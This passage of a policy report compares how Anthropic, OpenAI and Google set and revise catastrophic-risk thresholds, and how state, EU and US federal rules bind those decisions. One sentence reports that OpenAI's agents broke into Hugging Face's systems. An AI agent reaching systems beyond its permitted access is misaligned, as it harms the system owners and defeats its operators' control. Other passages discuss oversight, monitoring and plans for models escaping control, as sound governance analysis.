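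The first kind of model is much more common, so the rewrite probably takes more models out of the category than it brings in. The change is still defensible. If many models already met the old wording, it no longer singled out the dangerous ones, and replacing a specialist describes more precisely what people fear. But the old wording was in force in April, and anyone who held Anthropic to it would have expected the company either to declare that its models had crossed the threshold or to explain why they had not. In the change log, Anthropic gives only one reason for the new text, that it will "better track the threat model of concern", and does not list the models whose status changed.

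### OpenAI's rewrite of 2025 and the one still to come

OpenAI's second framework (April 2025) reduced four risk levels to two, High and Critical. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the change as a way to tie each level to specific commitments.

Critics disagreed about whether the new framework was weaker. The first version had a category for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. thezvi thought OpenAI was wrong to drop it, because the company would now have to wait until a danger was known before revising the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed critique, welcomed its removal and argued that the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

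In the first framework, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. The second provides for outside review if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. The same critic called the new provision "weaker but more honest", since in the critic's view OpenAI had not kept the original promise. The new thresholds were also vague. The High level for biology does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01 percent of novices to create a threat or all of them. The High level for cyber security depends on automation, although a model might make human attackers far more effective before it could automate their work.

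OpenAI made these changes before any of its models had reached High. It wrote in the framework that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. Three months later, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework a second time, 11 days after reporting that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Axios noted that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. The circumstances were more suspicious than those of the first rewrite, because OpenAI could have raised the threshold and then cleared Astra. Instead, it applied the 2025 wording on September 1 and found that Astra met the Critical threshold.

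The consequences of a Critical rating were much less settled than the threshold. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it did not contain such a standard. Under that rule, OpenAI could end a halt by writing down the safeguards itself. OpenAI worked out its requirements after it had the model, and then judged its own safeguards good enough for release. They may well have been good, but no one outside the company could compare them with a standard written beforehand.

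OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, described the company as still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI wanted to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) could continue. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, described the company's practices from research to release.

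These announcements suggest that the next version will have more rules for training and internal use. They leave open whether the High and Critical thresholds will change.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

A company can also write a future change into the policy itself by making its obligations depend on what rivals do. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exception under which the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version went much further, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Many readers nonetheless took Anthropic's promise to pause as unconditional, and GovAI faults the company for not correcting them.

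Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless. It now begins from weaker ones and promises to go further in three situations:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
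- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two promises are narrower than they look. "Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crossed only a weapons threshold would not trigger them. The second also requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, so one careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it. Version 3.4 adds, though, that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

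OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction by letting the company weaken its safeguards after a rival's risky release, as long as they remain stronger than the rival's. If two companies both followed this rule, neither could undercut the other. But if a third company has no such rule, its safeguards, plus some unspecified margin, become the new minimum for the other two. The main protection is then OpenAI's further condition that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

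The critic of the 2025 framework partly approved of the clause. OpenAI promises to share information to support its claim to be safer than the rival, and a company may be more willing to admit that its safeguards are inadequate if it has a legitimate way to do so. But the critic did not trust OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival.

### Should a company revise its thresholds at all?

The case for revising thresholds starts with how little companies knew when they wrote them. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. It defined the nearer safety levels in detail and deliberately left the later ones almost blank. In explaining version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic said it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, but those results were no longer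 enough to determine whether the risk was high or low.

Some early rules were also impossible to follow. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer so that a model could grow considerably between tests without passing a threshold unnoticed. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that no available technique could predict it with confidence. Keeping the number would have given the public a false sense of precision.

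Rigid thresholds can also discourage honesty. GovAI reports that Anthropic argued its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's authors first reacted badly to version 3.0, which openly dropped the promise to pause, but came to prefer it to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the exception that applied when rivals were careless, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added.

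The argument against revision is that a threshold is useful only if it can make a company do something it would otherwise avoid. Suppose the safeguards for a new model would cost $500 million in delays and lost sales, while rewriting the threshold would cost $50 million in damaged reputation. A company that considered only its finances would rewrite the threshold, and would comply only if rewriting cost more. Safeguards tend to cost more as models become more dangerous, and Anthropic warns that the strongest safeguards may be impossible for a single company to implement. A threshold that the company can rewrite is therefore least dependable for the most dangerous models.

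One company's revisions can also weaken other companies' frameworks. Many developers modelled theirs on Anthropic's, and GovAI worries that they will copy its looser commitments without the new risk reports that partly make up for them. GovAI also notes that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. OpenAI has since made a similar appeal in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calling for labs to pace development together, with government measures to change their incentives.

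Both arguments are sound, and they conflict less than they seem to. Companies need to be able to change their thresholds, but they should not be able to do so easily or alone.

### Telling a correction from an evasion

A change to a threshold deserves suspicion if the company makes it days before deciding whether a model has crossed that threshold. If no model is close, the change is unlikely to be an attempt to avoid the old rule. But timing is not conclusive, because the evidence that a threshold is badly worded usually arrives with the first model to approach it. A better test is whether the company applies the old wording to the current model before adopting the new one. OpenAI did this with Astra. Anthropic did it with Opus 4.6 and the threshold for automated research, but only just, and it never applied the old rule to the models it released that April.

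Published comparisons make quiet deletions harder. Anthropic's list of versions includes marked-up comparisons for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which were all fairly small updates, but none for 3.0, which changed the most. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but Anthropic could have published a table of every old commitment and what became of it. Readers would probably have noticed a blank entry for cyber attack. Instead, they had to rely on outsiders such as GovAI for the comparison.

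The effects of a change are more informative than the company's reasons for it. A company could publish the status of its current models under the old and new wordings and list any safeguard it no longer has to provide. By this test, the change to the sixfold buffer was a reasonable correction, since Anthropic gave up a number it could not calculate. It is harder to defend Anthropic's decision in the same review to double the permitted testing interval from three months to six after it finished a round of tests three days late. Anthropic explained that rushed testing produces worse results, which is probably true, but missing a deadline by three days is weak evidence for an extra three months.

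Outside approval of threshold changes would be the most convincing sign of good faith, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires it. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and outside reviewers comment on its risk reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company has begun to let independent groups examine its safeguards from inside the company. People in these roles can criticize how a company applies its thresholds, but they have no vote on the thresholds themselves.

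A company could remain free to tighten a threshold immediately but need outside agreement to loosen one. The outside body would also have to decide which kind of change the company was making. Anthropic's rewrite of its novel-weapons threshold raised the amount of help required from the model but lowered the amount of harm required from the weapon, so the company could have described it as either tightening or loosening.

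## Decisions by the developer, and the laws that bind it

Deciding on safety grounds whether to release a model takes three steps. First, someone must choose how much risk is acceptable. This is a value judgment, because no experiment can show whether faster drug discovery justifies a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a man-made epidemic. Second, someone must assess whether the model is capable enough to create that much risk, which is a factual question even when the evidence is poor. Third, someone must act on the result by releasing the model, restricting it or holding it back.

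The companies that build the most advanced language models mostly set the acceptable level of risk, test the models and decide whether to release them themselves. In US aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure and decides whether to certify the aircraft, while the manufacturer does much of the testing.

### Who decides at three companies

The table shows who does each job under Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

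| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the thresholds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them | The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes, and the chief executive or a delegate decides | "Corporate governance bodies" review changes |
| Measures the model | Staff experts, who draft a risk report | Staff run the tests, and the Safety Advisory Group judges the results | Staff, with outside experts "as needed" |
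| Decides what to do | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Can overrule the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some risk reports | The board | Nobody named |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, runs the policy. The officer helps write the rules, interprets unclear wording, approves releases under the rules and receives reports that colleagues have broken them. Staff can report violations to at least one other person, and a complaint about the officer must also reach a board member. The board and the Trust usually learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They must approve a decision only when a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in it.

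OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders whom the chief executive or a delegate appoints for one-year terms. It judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, but it can only make recommendations. Under the framework, the chief executive can act without the group, so the group cannot block a release by withholding an opinion. A board committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Of the three companies, OpenAI describes the clearest board power to overrule management, although directors have to learn of a problem in time to use it.

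Google gives much less detail. The governance section of its framework is a single paragraph, which *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, calls "thin". In an update on its AI responsibility work, Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum that approves Google DeepMind's model releases. It also describes a council on artificial general intelligence made up of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The main text of the framework mentions neither body.

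None of the three companies states how much risk may remain after it adds safeguards. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google wants the risk at an "acceptable level", and Anthropic explains in each report whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The people who decide on a release therefore also decide how much risk is acceptable, and they do so when a finished product is ready to be released.

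### The case for letting developers decide

Supporters of this arrangement can argue that developers have the best access to their models, know the most about them and can respond fastest.

The claim about access is largely true. A developer can test a model during training, switch off its safeguards and examine every version, while outsiders see only what the company shows them. But companies can share access, as OpenAI did when SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviewers to see risk reports with almost nothing removed. And developers lack some relevant information, including what governments know about potential attackers.

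Companies also employ many of the people who are best at designing these tests and at getting a model to perform at its best. This is a good reason to involve companies in measurement, but it gives them no special authority over how much danger the public should accept. An engineer can calculate the chance that a bridge will collapse without having the right to decide what chance is acceptable for the people who drive across it. Anthropic comes close to conceding this when it warns that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

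The argument from speed is the strongest of the three. OpenAI announced its first finding about Astra's cyber capability the day after reaching it, and tightened its internal controls at once. A regulator would have needed time just to get the test results. However, a company needs to act quickly when it imposes restrictions, but seldom when it lifts them. A law could let developers stop work immediately but require an outside body's agreement before they release a model above a threshold. Waiting would still have drawbacks, especially when defenders need the model to repair their software, so the outside body would need a deadline.

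A conflict of interest counts against all three arguments, because the people who judge whether a model is safe enough also answer for the company's revenue. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It publishes those goals partly to put pressure on itself, but calls them public goals rather than hard commitments.

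There is also some evidence of testing errors that favour the developer. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Leaving these out makes a model look weaker and therefore safer. Anthropic judged that it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much, and that none of the lapses it found had created more than minimal risk. That may be right, but the same company designed the tests, found the faults and decided how much they mattered.

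Anthropic published its own mistakes, and OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating that disrupted its work, so companies evidently do sometimes act against their short-term interests. But this evidence is limited. The public cannot tell whether companies would do the same if they had much more to lose, because in most cases outsiders see only the evidence that the company has chosen to release.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

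A precise framework would make a company's decisions easier to predict and check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the group SaferAI examined how precise existing frameworks are. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

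Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent, a "peer ceiling" three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, meaning who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
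| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without a scientific breakthrough, since other industries have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis is a harder problem, since a company that adopted the best practices of all twelve would still score only 39 percent.

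Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified dangers, and their plans for models that escape human control mostly described research they hoped to do. They also hedged important commitments with wording such as "may consider" a pause, which does not oblige a company to pause.

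The scores are better evidence of what companies have written than of how safe they are, because a company may do more or less than it writes down. The study also checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality. Scoring involved judgment, and the criteria came from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study. Another group might have chosen different criteria or weights. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores so that others could check their judgments.

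The ranking is also out of date. Anthropic rewrote its policy about two months later, and Google updated its framework in April 2026. Google's new version adds a governance section, but the section is a paragraph that names no decision-maker, so it does little to fill the gap the study found.

### What an outside reviewer can do

Anthropic has described in more detail than most companies how outsiders would check its decisions. An external reviewer receives the risk report and comments publicly on whether it contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where the reviewer disagrees and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. The reviewer also judges whether Anthropic was right to remove material from the public version.

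The independence rules bar a reviewing organization, the people who do the review and their superiors from having a financial interest in Anthropic. These individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants to avoid groups whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with AI companies. It chooses the reviewers, but the Trust must approve its choice. Reviewers may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

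Anthropic's policy gives reviewers no power to delay a release, change a threshold or require a safeguard, and Anthropic does not have to follow their recommendations. The timing further weakens their influence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before they send it to the board and the Trust. A reviewer receives it up to a week later and then has 30 days to comment, so the comments may arrive five weeks after the decision. By then, many of the models in the report will have been on sale for more than five weeks, because the report covers models already released. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviewers finish before the board and the Trust see the report.

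A full review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. If a model has crossed only a weapons threshold, Anthropic can publish a heavily redacted report without any review, unless the Trust asks for one. The Trust may also choose a private review, in which case the public might never see the criticism.

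Anthropic also commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it has followed its own procedures, but the check does not cover whether its decisions were good. A company could therefore pass by completing every step on time, even if it released a model that was too dangerous.

Reviewers still have some influence. Anthropic promises to share complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, so a critical review would reach many people who can compare it with the full evidence. A public warning from a respected group could also alarm customers or legislators. But these effects depend on someone else choosing to act. OpenAI promises less, since its Safety Advisory Group "may opt to" get independent opinions, which become part of the evidence the group considers.

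### What the laws require of thresholds

California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of these voluntary arrangements into law. GovAI notes that the rules build on frameworks companies had already written. This made the laws easier to apply, but it also left companies to set their own thresholds.

California's Senate Bill 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. According to the clause METR quotes, the framework must describe how the company defines and assesses the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The clause does not specify where any threshold should lie.

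The law defines catastrophe. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet the Californian and European rules. The framework covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

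OpenAI's capability thresholds hardly changed under the lower legal standard, even though a model probably needs less ability to help someone kill 50 people than to help them kill thousands. In the compliance document, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers, and the upper two tiers for biology and chemistry repeat the High and Critical thresholds of its Preparedness Framework almost word for word. OpenAI still chose how capable a model must be to count as a possible cause of a disaster on the scale set by California.

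The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. A court or regulator could then have disagreed with a company about whether a release was safe enough. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that moved it toward California's approach of published frameworks.

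The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" by large-scale effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, without specifying a number of deaths or an amount of damage in dollars. Its code of practice regulates the form of thresholds more closely than California does. For each systemic risk, a company that signs the code must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This is sensible because a company whose model has passed every threshold has no threshold left for detecting further danger.

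Astra has already reached the highest cyber tier in OpenAI's compliance document, because that tier has the same wording as the Critical threshold. To satisfy the code, OpenAI needs a higher tier, either in an update or in the fuller framework that the public document summarizes. OpenAI would decide what that tier contained.

European rules have also widened the list of dangers that OpenAI covers. The company had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but its compliance document includes "harmful manipulation", such as interference in elections. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release deals with the danger better than testing beforehand. That may be true of influence campaigns, which a company can often detect only from how people use a model. However, OpenAI lists no capability tiers for manipulation like those for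 other risks, so there is no threshold that anyone could check.

### Enforcing a company's own promises

The Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A fine of that size is also small compared with the cost of delaying a major model, so the embarrassment of a public case is probably the stronger deterrent. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

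A company has some choice about which of its promises carry this legal risk. Anthropic keeps its main policy separate from the documents it uses to comply with laws such as California's SB 53. OpenAI designated its compliance document, rather than its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. The compliance document leaves out the Preparedness Framework's rule about halting development of a Critical model. In it, OpenAI does promise not to release a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

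A law that holds companies to their own words can also reward vague wording. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that completes a simulated intrusion in more than half of its runs, while a competitor promises to take "appropriate measures" if a model seems dangerous. Each releases a model that succeeds in 60 percent of runs. The first company has clearly broken its framework and may be fined, while the second can argue that its measures were appropriate, although it took the same risk. The first could have avoided the breach by raising its limit to 70 percent before the release and publishing its reasons. OpenAI's framework commits it to publishing important updates, with justifications, within 30 days. The company presents these updates to its directors for oversight, but no outside body has to approve them.

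Legislators have reasons to leave the details to companies. A threshold written into a statute would soon be out of date, as AISI's intrusion simulations have shown, and legislators might choose a poor test that companies would then have to use for years. The laws also make it harder for a large developer to have no framework or to ignore the one it has published. A regulator could keep these advantages and still set the acceptable level of risk by letting companies propose tests and thresholds but requiring its approval before they take effect.

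Congress may override the state laws before anyone learns how well they work. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

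Under the Senate proposal, officials could stop a release even if the company had judged it acceptable under its own framework. The proposal's effect would depend largely on how the law defined "unsafe" and who had to prove it. Congress had not settled the matter by early December. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but considers a federal standard possible. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating comparable duties, US law would no longer require developers to follow their own thresholds.

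## Decisions by government, and the classified US threshold

The US government has its own threshold for dangerous models but keeps the level secret. In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump told officials to set the threshold. It concerns cyber capability, and the order calls a model above it a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, decides the level.

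### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of the order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

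The other task was to design a voluntary framework under which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

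The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be long before the public release. If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of power companies on October 31, government testers could start work on October 1. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public might get it in November or the following spring.

Section 3 also states that it does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Formally, a developer can skip the review and release its model, and the published text does not require safeguards for a covered model. Crossing the NSA's threshold, unlike reaching OpenAI's High level, only marks a model as one the government would like to see early.

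The order covers only cyber capability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service noted that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that sensitive details about models would accumulate in federal systems, which attackers could then target.

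### From the June suspension to the December deadlines

The government has also used compulsion. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide within 90 minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a nonprofit's lawsuit against the government. The complaint states that nobody had previously used this export authority to control access to an AI model. At first, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to "trusted partners" chosen by government agencies. The government did not publish the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

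The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed this two days later without describing the contents, and that the White House planned to discuss the framework with industry the next day. The framework itself is not classified, but an official reportedly said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy.

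On August 7 Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act from four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It sued them on September 1 to get a faster response. It also wants the names of the participating companies, the terms they accepted and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified benchmarks or the threshold. If it wins, the public will learn how the government reviews a model but not how capable a model must be to need review.

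According to the complaint, secrecy prevents others from checking the government's work. Congress cannot oversee a program whose terms it has not seen, and courts cannot review decisions they do not know about. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, independent safety researchers began working out how to prevent similar incidents, but they could not find out whether the government tests for that kind of failure in its review.

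Twenty-eight organizations, from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, sent President Trump a letter on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the two groups that led the effort, published the letter. The organizations accept that officials may have good reasons to withhold some parts, but they ask for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The framework was still unpublished over a month later, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

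Meanwhile, the administration had made a separate agreement with the largest companies. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", promising stronger internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

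On December 3 the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed that by December 31 each company would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

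These audits do not replace the secret framework. The companies hire the auditors themselves, and the published commitments do not mention the NSA's threshold or require the government to publish its rules for reviewing models.

The government may widen its review beyond cyber attack. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that in October the task force commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three areas of risk, one of which is biosecurity and dual-use applications. The task force has 120 days from the adoption of its charter, or until mid-February 2027.

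### Reasons to let the government decide

Governments have information about attackers and their targets that companies lack. Intelligence agencies may know which criminal groups are trying to use AI, what those groups already do well, and which weaknesses in power stations or water systems have not been fixed. Suppose two models get the same score on a public cybersecurity test, but only one is good at attacking the control equipment that most water utilities use. A developer might treat them alike, while an agency that knew about the equipment could see that one was much more dangerous.

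This is a good reason to involve the NSA in measuring cyber capability and to keep some tests secret, since a detailed benchmark could reveal what the agency knows about unrepaired flaws. It is a weaker reason to keep the procedure secret, because an attacker would learn little from how long a review takes or how a small company can request one.

Governments also have a better claim than companies to decide how much danger the public should accept, because voters can remove them. But this claim is weaker for the American threshold than for a law. Congress did not set the threshold or vote on how much risk it should allow. The President assigned the decision to the head of an intelligence agency, and voters cannot judge the threshold because it is classified.

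Unlike a developer, the government earns no revenue from releasing a model, but it has other interests. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems, so a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to the agency as well as dangerous. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that wants to use a model might be too willing to approve it or prefer to delay its release to others.

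Political interests could also affect decisions. After the June directive, Adam Thierer, a fellow at the libertarian R Street Institute, feared that officials would use their discretion against "politically unfavored actors" (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). He thought the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". The export controls lasted only 18 days, and officials may have had sound security reasons for them. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was based on security or politics.

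The June directive weakens one argument for leaving decisions to developers, that they can act faster than any regulator. Through it, the Commerce Department got two models withdrawn worldwide in an hour and a half.

### One agency as author and judge

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal, Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the technical knowledge to catch its errors.

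The order is less clear about this than the objection suggests. It assigns "such a determination" to the Director immediately after a passage about choosing the threshold, so the phrase may refer only to that choice. A later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model qualifies, without naming an official. The unpublished framework may settle the matter. But the NSA helps run the classified tests, so it will probably strongly influence individual decisions even if another official signs them.

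Many regulators, including the one for US aviation, both write a standard and apply it. Aircraft manufacturers can read the aviation standard, and outside engineers can argue that it is wrong. The NSA's double role is more worrying because its tests are secret. If a classified test contained a flaw like the label that gave OpenAI's models a hint, far fewer people would have a chance to notice it.

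Secrecy could also hide a change in the standard. Suppose the threshold is success in five out of ten classified exercises, and a model from a company the government relies on succeeds in six. Officials could throw out two of those successes by deciding that the exercises were unfair, which would put the model below the threshold, and outsiders would never know that officials had treated it differently from other models.

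### Companies that do not know the rule

The White House previewed the framework with a selected group of technology companies. Smaller and open-source developers were generally not included, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Large companies can therefore plan their releases around the review, while a smaller rival may not know what information the government will want or how much time to allow. The coalition warns in its letter that this could strengthen the biggest companies and help them shape the rules in their own favour.

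The order partly addresses this objection by letting any developer ask whether its model qualifies. A company that could get a quick and reliable answer would not need to know the threshold. But it would still need to know whom to ask, what it would have to hand over and what it was agreeing to, all of which the government could publish without revealing any test questions.

Even the framework's scope is uncertain. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes it as a review of certain models whose developers do not release their code. If so, it may leave out models with downloadable weights, which are the hardest to control after release. If it includes them, it is unclear how early access for trusted partners would work for a developer that normally releases its model to everyone at once.

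Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares the framework to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. The comparison works well for the procedure but less well for the tests, because publishing the tests could help someone attack a power station, while publishing the definition of fraud carries no such risk. The government could meet most of the criticism by publishing the procedure and keeping the tests secret.

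### When a voluntary review works as a licence

Critics have faulted the order both for doing too little and for giving officials too much power. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that it started a workable system but should have made it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and is designed to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

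Both can be right, because the order is voluntary but the government has other ways to put pressure on a developer. A company deciding whether to submit a model for review might expect taking part to delay the release by a month. Refusing carries no penalty under the order, but the company would know that Anthropic lost worldwide access to two models in 90 minutes. Even if it thought the chance of similar treatment was only 5 percent, it might choose the delay, since a sudden suspension would cut off customers who had built products on its model. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

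The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. The government issued the June directive before the framework existed, so the directive was not a punishment for Anthropic refusing the review. Protect Democracy also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to government-approved partners. It alleges this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot confirm from its own knowledge. No public record shows a company trying to release a covered model without review and being stopped.

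If the review does work as a licence, developers bear the burdens of licensing without the usual protections. Under an ordinary licensing law, an applicant can read the criteria, expect a decision within a set time, get reasons for a refusal and appeal to a court. Executive Order 14409 gives companies no rights they can enforce against the government. Even a developer that objects to licensing in principle might be better off under an open licensing system than with a voluntary review it is afraid to refuse.

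Before Trump signed the order, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed a more formal system, in which an office could impose civil penalties on companies that did not comply. The group also wanted developers to report serious incidents involving any model, released or not. It cited the unauthorized access to Mythos, which showed that a model can cause a security problem before its general release. Even a strict review before release would not catch such an incident.

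### Independent assessors and what they would cost

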